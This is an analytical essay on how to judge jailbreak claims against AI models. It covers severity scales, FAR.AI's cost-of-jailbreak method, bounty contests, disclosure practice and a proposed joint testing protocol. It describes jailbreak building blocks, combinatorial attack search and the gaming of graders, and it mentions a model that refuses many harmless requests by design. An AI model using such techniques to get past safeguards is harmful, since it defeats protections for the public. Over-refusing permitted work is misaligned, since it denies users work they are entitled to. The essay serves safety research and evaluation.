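Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong." CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its praise for the old safeguards would be awkward for the government. But this is Anthropic's summary, and the post doesn't quote the researchers or give their results. Safeguards can be very strong in general and still fail against one technique. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* also reports that CAISI endorsed the safeguards, but it is describing Anthropic's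 announcement, so it isn't a second source.

### What ended the standoff

Lutnick's letter of 30 June relied mainly on promises from Anthropic. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), it cited the company's agreement to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had also reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's phrase for this risk, the "diversion risks now presented". That wording could mean either that Anthropic had fixed a serious danger or that officials had overestimated the danger.

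Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warning of serious jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for jailbreaks, and opened a programme for outsiders to report them. Anthropic didn't change its view of the original finding. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce that put the models back where they had been before the government stepped in.

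The conflict also had causes other than the jailbreak. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had been threatened with export controls by officials because it had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company with suspected ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls then. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over a separate matter, though Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Because of these other issues, better evidence about the bypass might not have ended the standoff sooner, and its end is not evidence about the bypass.

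In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of releasing the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

His answers leave open whether CAISI had tried Amazon's technique before the order, which came less than a day after Jassy's call, or had only assessed what the underlying model could do. Assessing the model could show that Mythos 5's abilities are dangerous, which Anthropic had said itself, but not that Fable 5's users could reach them. If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI has since tested both versions of the safeguards, so the government may already have the results that would show who was right about severity.

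## How serious is a break, and what would it cost an attacker?

In July 2026 two organisations tried to replace "broken or not" with a scale. Anthropic, whose Fable 5 had just returned to the market, published a draft system for rating the severity of jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak.

### Four axes and five levels

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

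- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if an expert has to pick the useful answers out of many bad ones.
- Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
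- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores 0.

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. Anthropic says the scorer may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software or the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon.

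The scorer needs that discretion because adding up the axis scores can hide a dangerous result. A jailbreak that scored 1 on every axis would have the same total as one that scored 4 for capability gain and 0 on the rest. Yet the second might give its user an expert-level attack on a program that runs in every bank.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many hacking tasks as CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0.

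### Log4Shell then and now

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at two different times, and the jailbreak's severity differs even though the model does the same thing. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw, the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and rates as more severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

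That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that free tools already find. But it means that a CJS level needs a date, and that a slow assessment favours the developer. If rival models catch up while the company investigates, a jailbreak that was serious when reported may be informational by the time it gets a level. Both sides should therefore agree on a date for the comparison, preferably the day of the report.

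A level of CJS-0 is also poor evidence that the safeguard works because, as with Amazon's technique, someone might be able to use the same jailbreak to find much harder flaws.

### Should a developer rate its own failures?

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility. Anthropic had an obvious interest here. It published the four criteria on 30 June, in the same announcement as the comparison with other models. Under that comparison, Amazon's technique would show zero capability gain and so rate CJS-0.

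The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but it applies only to the total. A developer that wants a low level can give low scores on the axes, and a zero on the first one is enough. Outsiders also find capability gain the hardest score to check, because it depends on what the unrestricted model can do. On the government's account, Amazon's technique unlocked the abilities of Mythos 5 and might have scored 4 for capability gain. If both sides had had the scale in June, they would have known which comparison to argue about, but they would still have needed someone to run it.

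The criterion is reasonable regardless of who wrote it. The more serious problem is that the developer may also do the scoring. Resilient Cyber would like the scale to move to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation working on its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

Resilient Cyber also objects that none of the four axes covers what the model has access to. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers. Software security had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 rating on which Anthropic modelled its scale. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines, partly because the scores don't reflect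 whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is an earlier attempt, with a published formula. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and ranks them from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first three are the shares of vendors, models and forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and the last is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers rated at 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

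The formula has no term for capability gain. One of 0DIN's standard tests asks for text from the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, which anyone can borrow from a library. If a model recites it, the jailbreak earns points for quality, whereas Anthropic's first rule, if it applied outside hacking, would end the scoring at once. The formula can also underrate a jailbreak that provides a large capability gain. 0DIN counts up to 5 vendors and 31 models, so a jailbreak that works on only one model can't score above about 6.5, even if that model is the only one able to design a new kind of attack.

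0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* says that the company uses its formula to score hundreds of submissions each month and has added seven attributes for kinds of harm the formula used to miss.

Anthropic's scale doesn't appear to have got beyond a draft, and no government is known to have adopted it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). These criteria correspond to three of Anthropic's four axes. If the Forum's version were adopted instead, more companies would share the authorship, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) shows that its members are AI developers, so the credibility objection would remain.

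### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind FAR.AI's ranking. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional framings, encodings and false claims of authority, most of which they adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced attacker on their team put together another 500 by hand. They tried all 1,500 on four models, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

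Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they dropped weak combinations early. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 54 of the full 72. They call a combination that reaches 54 in any one domain a universal jailbreak.

To turn this into a price, they imagine an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, tests each on 8 requests, and runs the promising ones on 103 to make sure they are reliable. The expected cost is

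price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × overlap.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in ten passes the first test. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. If one in 50 turns out to be universal, the search costs 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. The overlap factor raises the price when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks. A factor of 1.5 would bring the total to about $66. (These inputs are invented.)

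The table gives the results from July 2026. The last two rows leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Headline price | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
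| Price by domain, weak combinations dropped early | $102–206 | $307–581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Price by domain, every combination fully tested | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

### What $58 and $14,000 mean

The headline $58 is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, not a result of the formula. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". That overstates the result, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The announcement also puts the price for hacking at $24, while the formula gives $206.

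The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound from a search that found nothing. If none of 1,000 random combinations of the building blocks is universal, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations are. An attacker would then expect to try more than 300 before finding one. But there are over 100 million possible combinations, and 3 in 1,000 of those is 300,000, so the search doesn't rule out a great many universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 that FAR.AI didn't happen to draw.

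FAR.AI's "over a hundredfold" gap between the models also compares measured prices with a floor. Dropping weak combinations early cut the measured prices by roughly 80% to 90% but left the floor at $14,200, so the floor seems to describe an attacker who tests nearly every combination in full. For that attacker, Fable 5's price is at least 15 times Grok 4.5's in the domains where Grok broke, but only a little over twice Gemini's in hacking. The models stay in the same order, as they did under every change Timm and colleagues made to the formula's settings, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Even Grok 4.5 has the same $14,200 floor in biology, so that floor mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched.

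The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak is harder to reach than it looks, because the language model that judged the answers, using three tests, missed many successes. Against 600 answers labelled by people, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If it misses that many from the strongest combinations too, a combination that works on 90% of requests would measure 69% and fail, and only one that works on about 98% would reach 75%. FAR.AI has therefore probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini. The judge's miss rate on the stronger models is unknown, because the labelled sample contained no successes against a Claude or GPT model.

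Timm and colleagues state several other limits. They tested only fixed prompts, which left out attacks that adapt after a refusal, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which has got past Anthropic's classifiers. They also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or gave an attacker any real advantage. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test was not the hardest possible.

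The dollar price reflects one toolkit, and Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools it is only a relative measure. Their results also show that the price depends heavily on skill. On Gemini, a random searcher has to try about 56 combinations to find a universal one, while nearly half of the expert's choices worked. The price leaves out the expert's wages, the cost of building the toolkit and any accounts the company suspends. A price of $14,000 would deter a bored teenager but not a government or a criminal gang.

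The price is more reliable as a ranking. The expert's choices and the random ones succeeded in largely the same places, and a different tester's results are consistent with this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's figures cover newer models and use a different unit, so the agreement is only suggestive.

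A model could also get the best possible price under FAR.AI's measure by refusing everything, because the measure gives no credit for answering harmless requests. This makes a model like Fable 5, which blocks many harmless requests on purpose, look better than it should. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

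### Three claims in one week

In late July 2026, three claims became public within a week. A jailbreaker claimed to have a universal jailbreak for all models but didn't publish it. The press reported that Cisco's attacks had succeeded up to 88% of the time. FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | The jailbreaker | Cisco | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
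| Models | "All" | 15 older ones | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two others |
| Success means | Unknown | One attack reached its goal | One technique unlocked 75% of a domain |
| Attacker | Unknown | Adapts during a conversation | Sends fixed prompts |
| Budget | Unknown | 6,986 attacks in all | 1,500 combinations |

Cisco's and FAR.AI's results don't conflict, because the two tested different models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's report dated 27 May, covers neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. The 88.30% rate is for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the rate fell to 43.47%. The five Claude models ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%. The 88% covers every kind of harm in Cisco's test, including getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, although Constantin ties it to questions about biological weapons.

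The two results would be compatible even for the same model, because Cisco averaged over many techniques and requests. A technique that worked on 11% of FAR.AI's 72 requests in a domain would work on 8 of them, far short of 54. The two tests largely agree on the companies they both cover, since Cisco also got its highest rates on models from xAI and Google.

The jailbreaker's and FAR.AI's claims come closest to a real conflict, if "all models" includes Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, FAR.AI reported only that 1,500 fixed combinations had failed, and said this did not prove security. A new technique, or one that adapts to refusals, could succeed without contradicting that result.

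FAR.AI and Davies may also mean different things by "universal". In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards with leading developers, reserves the word for jailbreaks that let users carry out harmful processes needing many interactions with the model. A technique could unlock 54 separate questions and still fail halfway through a long project, or help a user complete one project and fail on most of FAR.AI's list.

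The jailbreaker's silence isn't strong evidence of a bluff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Anthropic had opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 by then, but it covered only hacking. Still, a claim that nobody can test is weak evidence against results that others can examine. Running the technique on FAR.AI's 360 requests would settle whether it meets that definition of a universal jailbreak. If it did, FAR.AI's floor could still be right about the cost of a random search, but anyone who had the technique, for example because it had been published, would pay only for the requests.

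None of the three claims has enough evidence to support a CJS level. Cisco didn't measure capability gain and tested mostly outside hacking, and the jailbreaker showed no output. FAR.AI comes nearest with its hacking jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. They work on most requests, need little skill, and use some building blocks that can be found online in about fifteen minutes, so they would score high on three axes. But the level also depends on capability gain. Under the criteria that Resilient Cyber quotes from Anthropic, capability gain is low if other widely available models can do the same, and the draft doesn't specify whether a jailbroken rival counts. If it does, xAI could point to Gemini and Google to Grok, and both could claim CJS-0 while an attacker used whichever model was easier to jailbreak.

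## What procedure could both sides accept?

A severity scale is of little use while the developer and the researcher disagree about whether the attack worked. In 2000 a group of music companies tried to prevent such disagreements by running a contest with published rules, but seven months later the group threatened some of the contestants with legal action.

### The music industry's contest

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and technology companies, wanted a watermark that would let music players reject pirated songs. In September 2000 it invited the public to break six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks. Craver, McGregor and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, took part and describe the rules in *Reading Between the Lines*. For each watermark, contestants got one song with and without the mark, plus a second marked song. They had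 three weeks to produce a copy of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They didn't get the detector, but could send copies to an online "oracle" that reported whether they had met the challenge.

The oracles accepted the team's attacks on all four watermarks. But in November, SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said three of the six technologies had apparently survived the contest's 447 submissions. According to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000), he said contestants had hacked two others, although the judges couldn't repeat one of those attacks on other music. A vendor had withdrawn the sixth.

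SDMI had applied two more tests after the oracle. Expert listeners, known as "golden ears", judged the sound of the altered song, and the attack had to work on three different songs. According to Linux Today's extract from *Salon*'s coverage, attacks on all three watermarks still in the contest passed the oracle. The attack on Verance's watermark then failed the listening test by two votes to one, and the attack on another watermark failed on one or two of the three songs.

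Both tests were reasonable, since a pirated song has little appeal if it sounds terrible, but contestants couldn't run either of them. The Register (2000) reports that the second stage had no oracle, which left SDMI alone to judge the results. Craver and colleagues had also understood the oracle to check both the sound and the mark.

The team had given up any prize money because winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement. It said it had always wanted to find out whether pirates could defeat the technologies in use, and SDMI's decision about prizes didn't answer that. This was a fair objection, and a two-to-one vote is weak evidence that Verance's watermark was secure. But the team hadn't fully proved its case either. Its two attacks on one of the watermarks passed the golden-ear test, but Craver and colleagues acknowledged a continuing debate about the sound quality of the rest and said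 they were confident they could refine the attacks.

The contest also simulated piracy poorly. Contestants had less information than a pirate who could take apart a player, and they had to stop using the music after three weeks. For one technology that wasn't a watermark, the oracle rejected even SDMI's own correct examples as "invalid", and SDMI never repaired the oracle. If the oracle did this to every contestant, the lack of successful attacks on that technology would not be evidence that it was secure.

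In April 2001 SDMI's secretary, Oppenheim (2001), asked the team to withdraw its paper from a workshop and have the distributed copies destroyed. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, he warned of action under US copyright law and wrote that disclosing anything that might help people remove Verance's watermark "would seriously jeopardize the technology". Yet by SDMI's count, the attacks on that watermark had failed. Both statements could be true if the attack was close to working, but then the November result offered little assurance. The researchers went to court for the right to publish and, according to EFF's *Felten v RIAA*, dropped the case after receiving assurances. Their paper appeared in August 2001. SDMI suspended its work that year, and Chiariglione later explained that none of the submitted technologies had met its requirements.

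### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic's contest for its Constitutional Classifiers had clearer rules. These classifiers screen requests to a chatbot and its answers, and learn from examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and that 183 took an active part. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got all ten answered. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

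None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to sell. The grader was also weaker than the safeguard. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grader, either by submitting very long answers that picked up more points or by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding that report was fair in a test of the classifier, but it wouldn't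 have been fair in a test of the whole service, because a user would have received those tokens.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic ruled that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second case borderline, partly because the participant had fed the model parts of an answer. It said the other two didn't meet the criteria in its contest guidelines.

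Like SDMI's members, Anthropic was judging attacks on its own product. But it published both counts, four and one, with its reasons, and paid all four participants a total of $55,000. It also checked its grader and found that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have patched them and investigated suspicious accounts.

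### What failed attacks show

Suppose that n independent attempts each have the same chance p of success. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures.

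This limit applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those already made. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent about 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the classifiers. No single jailbreak got answers to all the test questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's, so the limit is about one success per 190,000 queries. Experts working outside the programme nonetheless found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success doesn't contradict the limit, because their attempts were not drawn in the same way as the participants' queries.

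Counting queries also exaggerates the evidence, because one person may send thousands of variations on an idea that was never going to work. If we count people instead, none of the original bounty's 183 participants succeeded, so up to about 1.6% of similar people might have. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, everyone in a group of 183 would fail 58% of the time, so the two results are compatible with the systems being equally hard to break.

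In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the latest version in about 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers had found four for an older design in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce none 32% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement. Lesser breaks, which unlocked more than five of the eight questions, provide slightly better evidence. Testers found one, whereas at the older rate they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or fewer about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

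The new version improved more clearly in usability, flagging only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A month later the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that has got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Limits calculated from the bounty queries don't apply to that kind of attack.

### Reporting a break outside a contest

People also find jailbreaks when no contest is running. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report them. For jailbreaks related to weapons, both companies require researchers to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. Both companies grade the reports by criteria that the researchers can't see. At other developers, researchers may have no one to contact. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper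 emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 much better. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports. They attribute its openness to pressure from the shutdown, not to any difference in risk. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he stands to gain from more outside testing, but researchers can check the programmes' terms themselves.

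iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December and based on an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a researcher who says Anthropic marked his jailbreak "resolved" and then didn't answer his further reports. He says he tried again and Claude was vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. He calls the technique Inception, a name that also appears in CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). This is one side's account. "Resolved" might mean that Anthropic had blocked the prompts everywhere or on one model, or had decided to take no action. If Anthropic gave the version and date of the repair, a third party with the prompts could check it in minutes.

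The CVE list, which numbers publicly known software flaws, can record such disagreements without deciding who is right. If a vendor denies that an entry describes a real flaw, the entry can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and links to both sides' arguments. An entry for Amazon's finding could have left out the prompts and given the version of Fable 5, the type of task and both companies' positions. Instead, the public had to piece these details together from competing statements and anonymous officials.

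A tag can stay in place for years, so somebody still has to run the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and coordinate repairs between companies, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

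### Why cryptographers agree sooner

In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, PostQuantum.com reported.

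Cryptographers could quickly decide whether the attack on HAWK was a break because designers of cryptographic schemes state in advance how much work an attack should take. A scheme with 128-bit strength should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and halving 128 bits leaves 2⁶⁴ steps, roughly 18 quintillion times fewer. Cryptographers count any attack that takes fewer steps than the designers stated as a break, even if it is impractical to run. They can discuss its practical severity separately.

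A panel can also limit what people conclude from a result. On 30 November Anthropic published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several newer encryption standards, mainly a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the panel could concentrate on which systems the findings affected.

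Most AI safeguards lack at least one of the things that make this possible.

| Safeguard | Can outsiders examine the exact system? | Is a break exactly defined? | Can anyone check a claimed break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published signature scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardened image classifier | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial watermark | No | Only for the mark, not for the quality of the copy | Only with the developer's detector |
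| Unlearning in an open-weight model | Yes | In theory | They can recover answers, but may not be able to show where those came from |
| Filters on a hosted chatbot | No | No | Only while that version is running |

Mathematics is only part of the explanation. HAWK's designers also had less to lose, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Verance's watermark was already on DVD-Audio discs when Oppenheim wrote his letter, and Fable 5 was a product with paying customers.

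AI developers could still copy the practice of stating a number in advance. For example, a company might claim that nobody with 100 hours and 10,000 queries can find a single technique that gets the model to answer more than half of a given list of questions. Everyone would then know what counted as a break, even if the company had set the figure too low.

### Who runs the test?

Government institutes can examine details that a company won't publish, and their testers can be more skilled than most bounty hunters. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to its models and safeguards so they could test both before release. It also promised to share new safeguards built in response to serious jailbreaks.

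CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for reviewing reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate the risk and decide what to make public. Testing other models would have given officials an independent version of the comparison that Anthropic ran in June. But CAISI belongs to the department that took Fable 5 offline, so a developer might not accept it as the only judge of a dispute with the government.

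The same problem arises when one side picks the expert. Katie Moussouris, who assessed the Fable 5 report for Anthropic, said she wasn't being paid, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). That removes one reason for doubt, but Anthropic still chose her. Each side could instead name one expert, and those two could choose a third, as parties often do in commercial arbitration.

The two sides can also replicate a test together, which takes fewer resources. Comparing code and results exposed mistakes in the tests of TAR and in the attack on Fort's image classifier. It resolved much less of the dispute over Sabre, because the developers kept changing which version of the defense was the real one.

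### Who has to prove what?

A researcher who says a safeguard is broken should have to show a working attack on a named version of it. Nobody can reasonably ask the developer to prove that no attack exists.

Once somebody has reproduced the attack, the developer should have to support any reply it makes. If it says that another filter would have stopped the answer, or that it fixed the problem last week, it has the logs and old versions that would show this. The researcher has to support any further claim that the attack takes little time or money, or that it usually works. A company that advertises a 99% block rate needs evidence for that figure even if nobody has attacked the product.

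Regulators may have to act before anyone has proved anything. Suspending a model makes sense if

chance that the claim is true × harm the suspension would prevent > cost of the suspension.

Suppose a week offline costs $50 million and a real break would cause $5 billion of harm in that week. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a real break is above 1%, but a chance that low is far from enough to justify saying publicly that the safeguard has failed. Officials who suspend on such weak evidence should set a date for a proper test and lift the order if the test doesn't support the claim of a break. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the government lifted them without publishing a test result.

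### A protocol

The steps below combine what worked in these cases with remedies for what went wrong.

1. Each side writes down its claim in a form that a test could refute. "Fable 5 is broken" won't do, but "this technique finds at least 20 of these 50 flaws" will.
2. They agree on the attacker's access and knowledge, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of the exact version, including its filters. It can patch the live product immediately without destroying the evidence.
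3. They agree on the judge and on every condition for success, including any listening test or grounds for excluding a result. Attackers get to see how the judge scores some sample answers.
4. They set the budget in attempts, hours, money and accounts, and say what result would be inconclusive. If the developer claims a failure rate below 1% per attempt, the test needs at least 300 independent attempts, and more if any succeed.
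5. They exchange code, prompts, random seeds and logs, or give them to a third party.
6. The tester checks the equipment. The attack should work on an unguarded model, and the guarded one should answer harmless requests. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, also recommend sending each request without the attack first, to show how much the attack adds. Checks like these would have exposed SDMI's faulty oracle on the first day.
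7. The tester reproduces the original result, then gives the attacker the agreed budget to adapt the attack. The final score comes from requests that nobody used while adapting it.
8. By a date fixed at the start, they publish the counts and both sides' interpretations. If the developer has since repaired the system, the tester repeats the attack on the new version and reports that result separately.

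Suppose 12 of 300 new requests get a harmful answer on the first try, and 90 do within ten tries. The developer may write that its safeguard stops 96% of first attempts, with a 95% Wilson interval of 93% to 98%. The researcher may write that an attacker who makes up to ten tries per request gets a harmful answer to 30% of requests. Both statements would appear beside the same table of results, and both would have to include the number of tries.

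The procedure needs deadlines, because a developer could otherwise use it to delay publication. If the developer doesn't reply within, say, two weeks, the third party can test the public product and publish the results without the developer's input. The procedure also needs funding, because few independent researchers can afford 300 expert-judged trials. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse whose rewards developers would jointly fund, and the same fund could cover testing.

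### When the details are dangerous

Publishing all the prompts and answers would let others check the result, but it could also give them instructions for making a weapon. Testers can partly avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers are safe to share. Sharma and colleagues gave participants weapons-related questions of this kind, and the tests of the jailbreak tax used ordinary mathematics. The developer then has to show that its filters treat these substitutes the same way they treat dangerous questions.

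A researcher can also prove which prompts they had without making them public. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The researcher publishes the hash of the prompts on the day of the report and gives the prompts only to the tester, who can later confirm that they haven't changed. The developer can also publish hashes of the model and its filters, which would have prevented the arguments over Sabre's versions.

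Confidentiality agreements should cover only what would help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies about the problem without asking permission.

A company has a weaker case for hiding how its safeguard works, because attackers may find out anyway. SDMI told contestants nothing about how its watermarks worked. After analysing one of them, Craver and colleagues searched the patent records and found a patent that appeared to describe the same scheme. It had been awarded to a company that had since become part of Verance.
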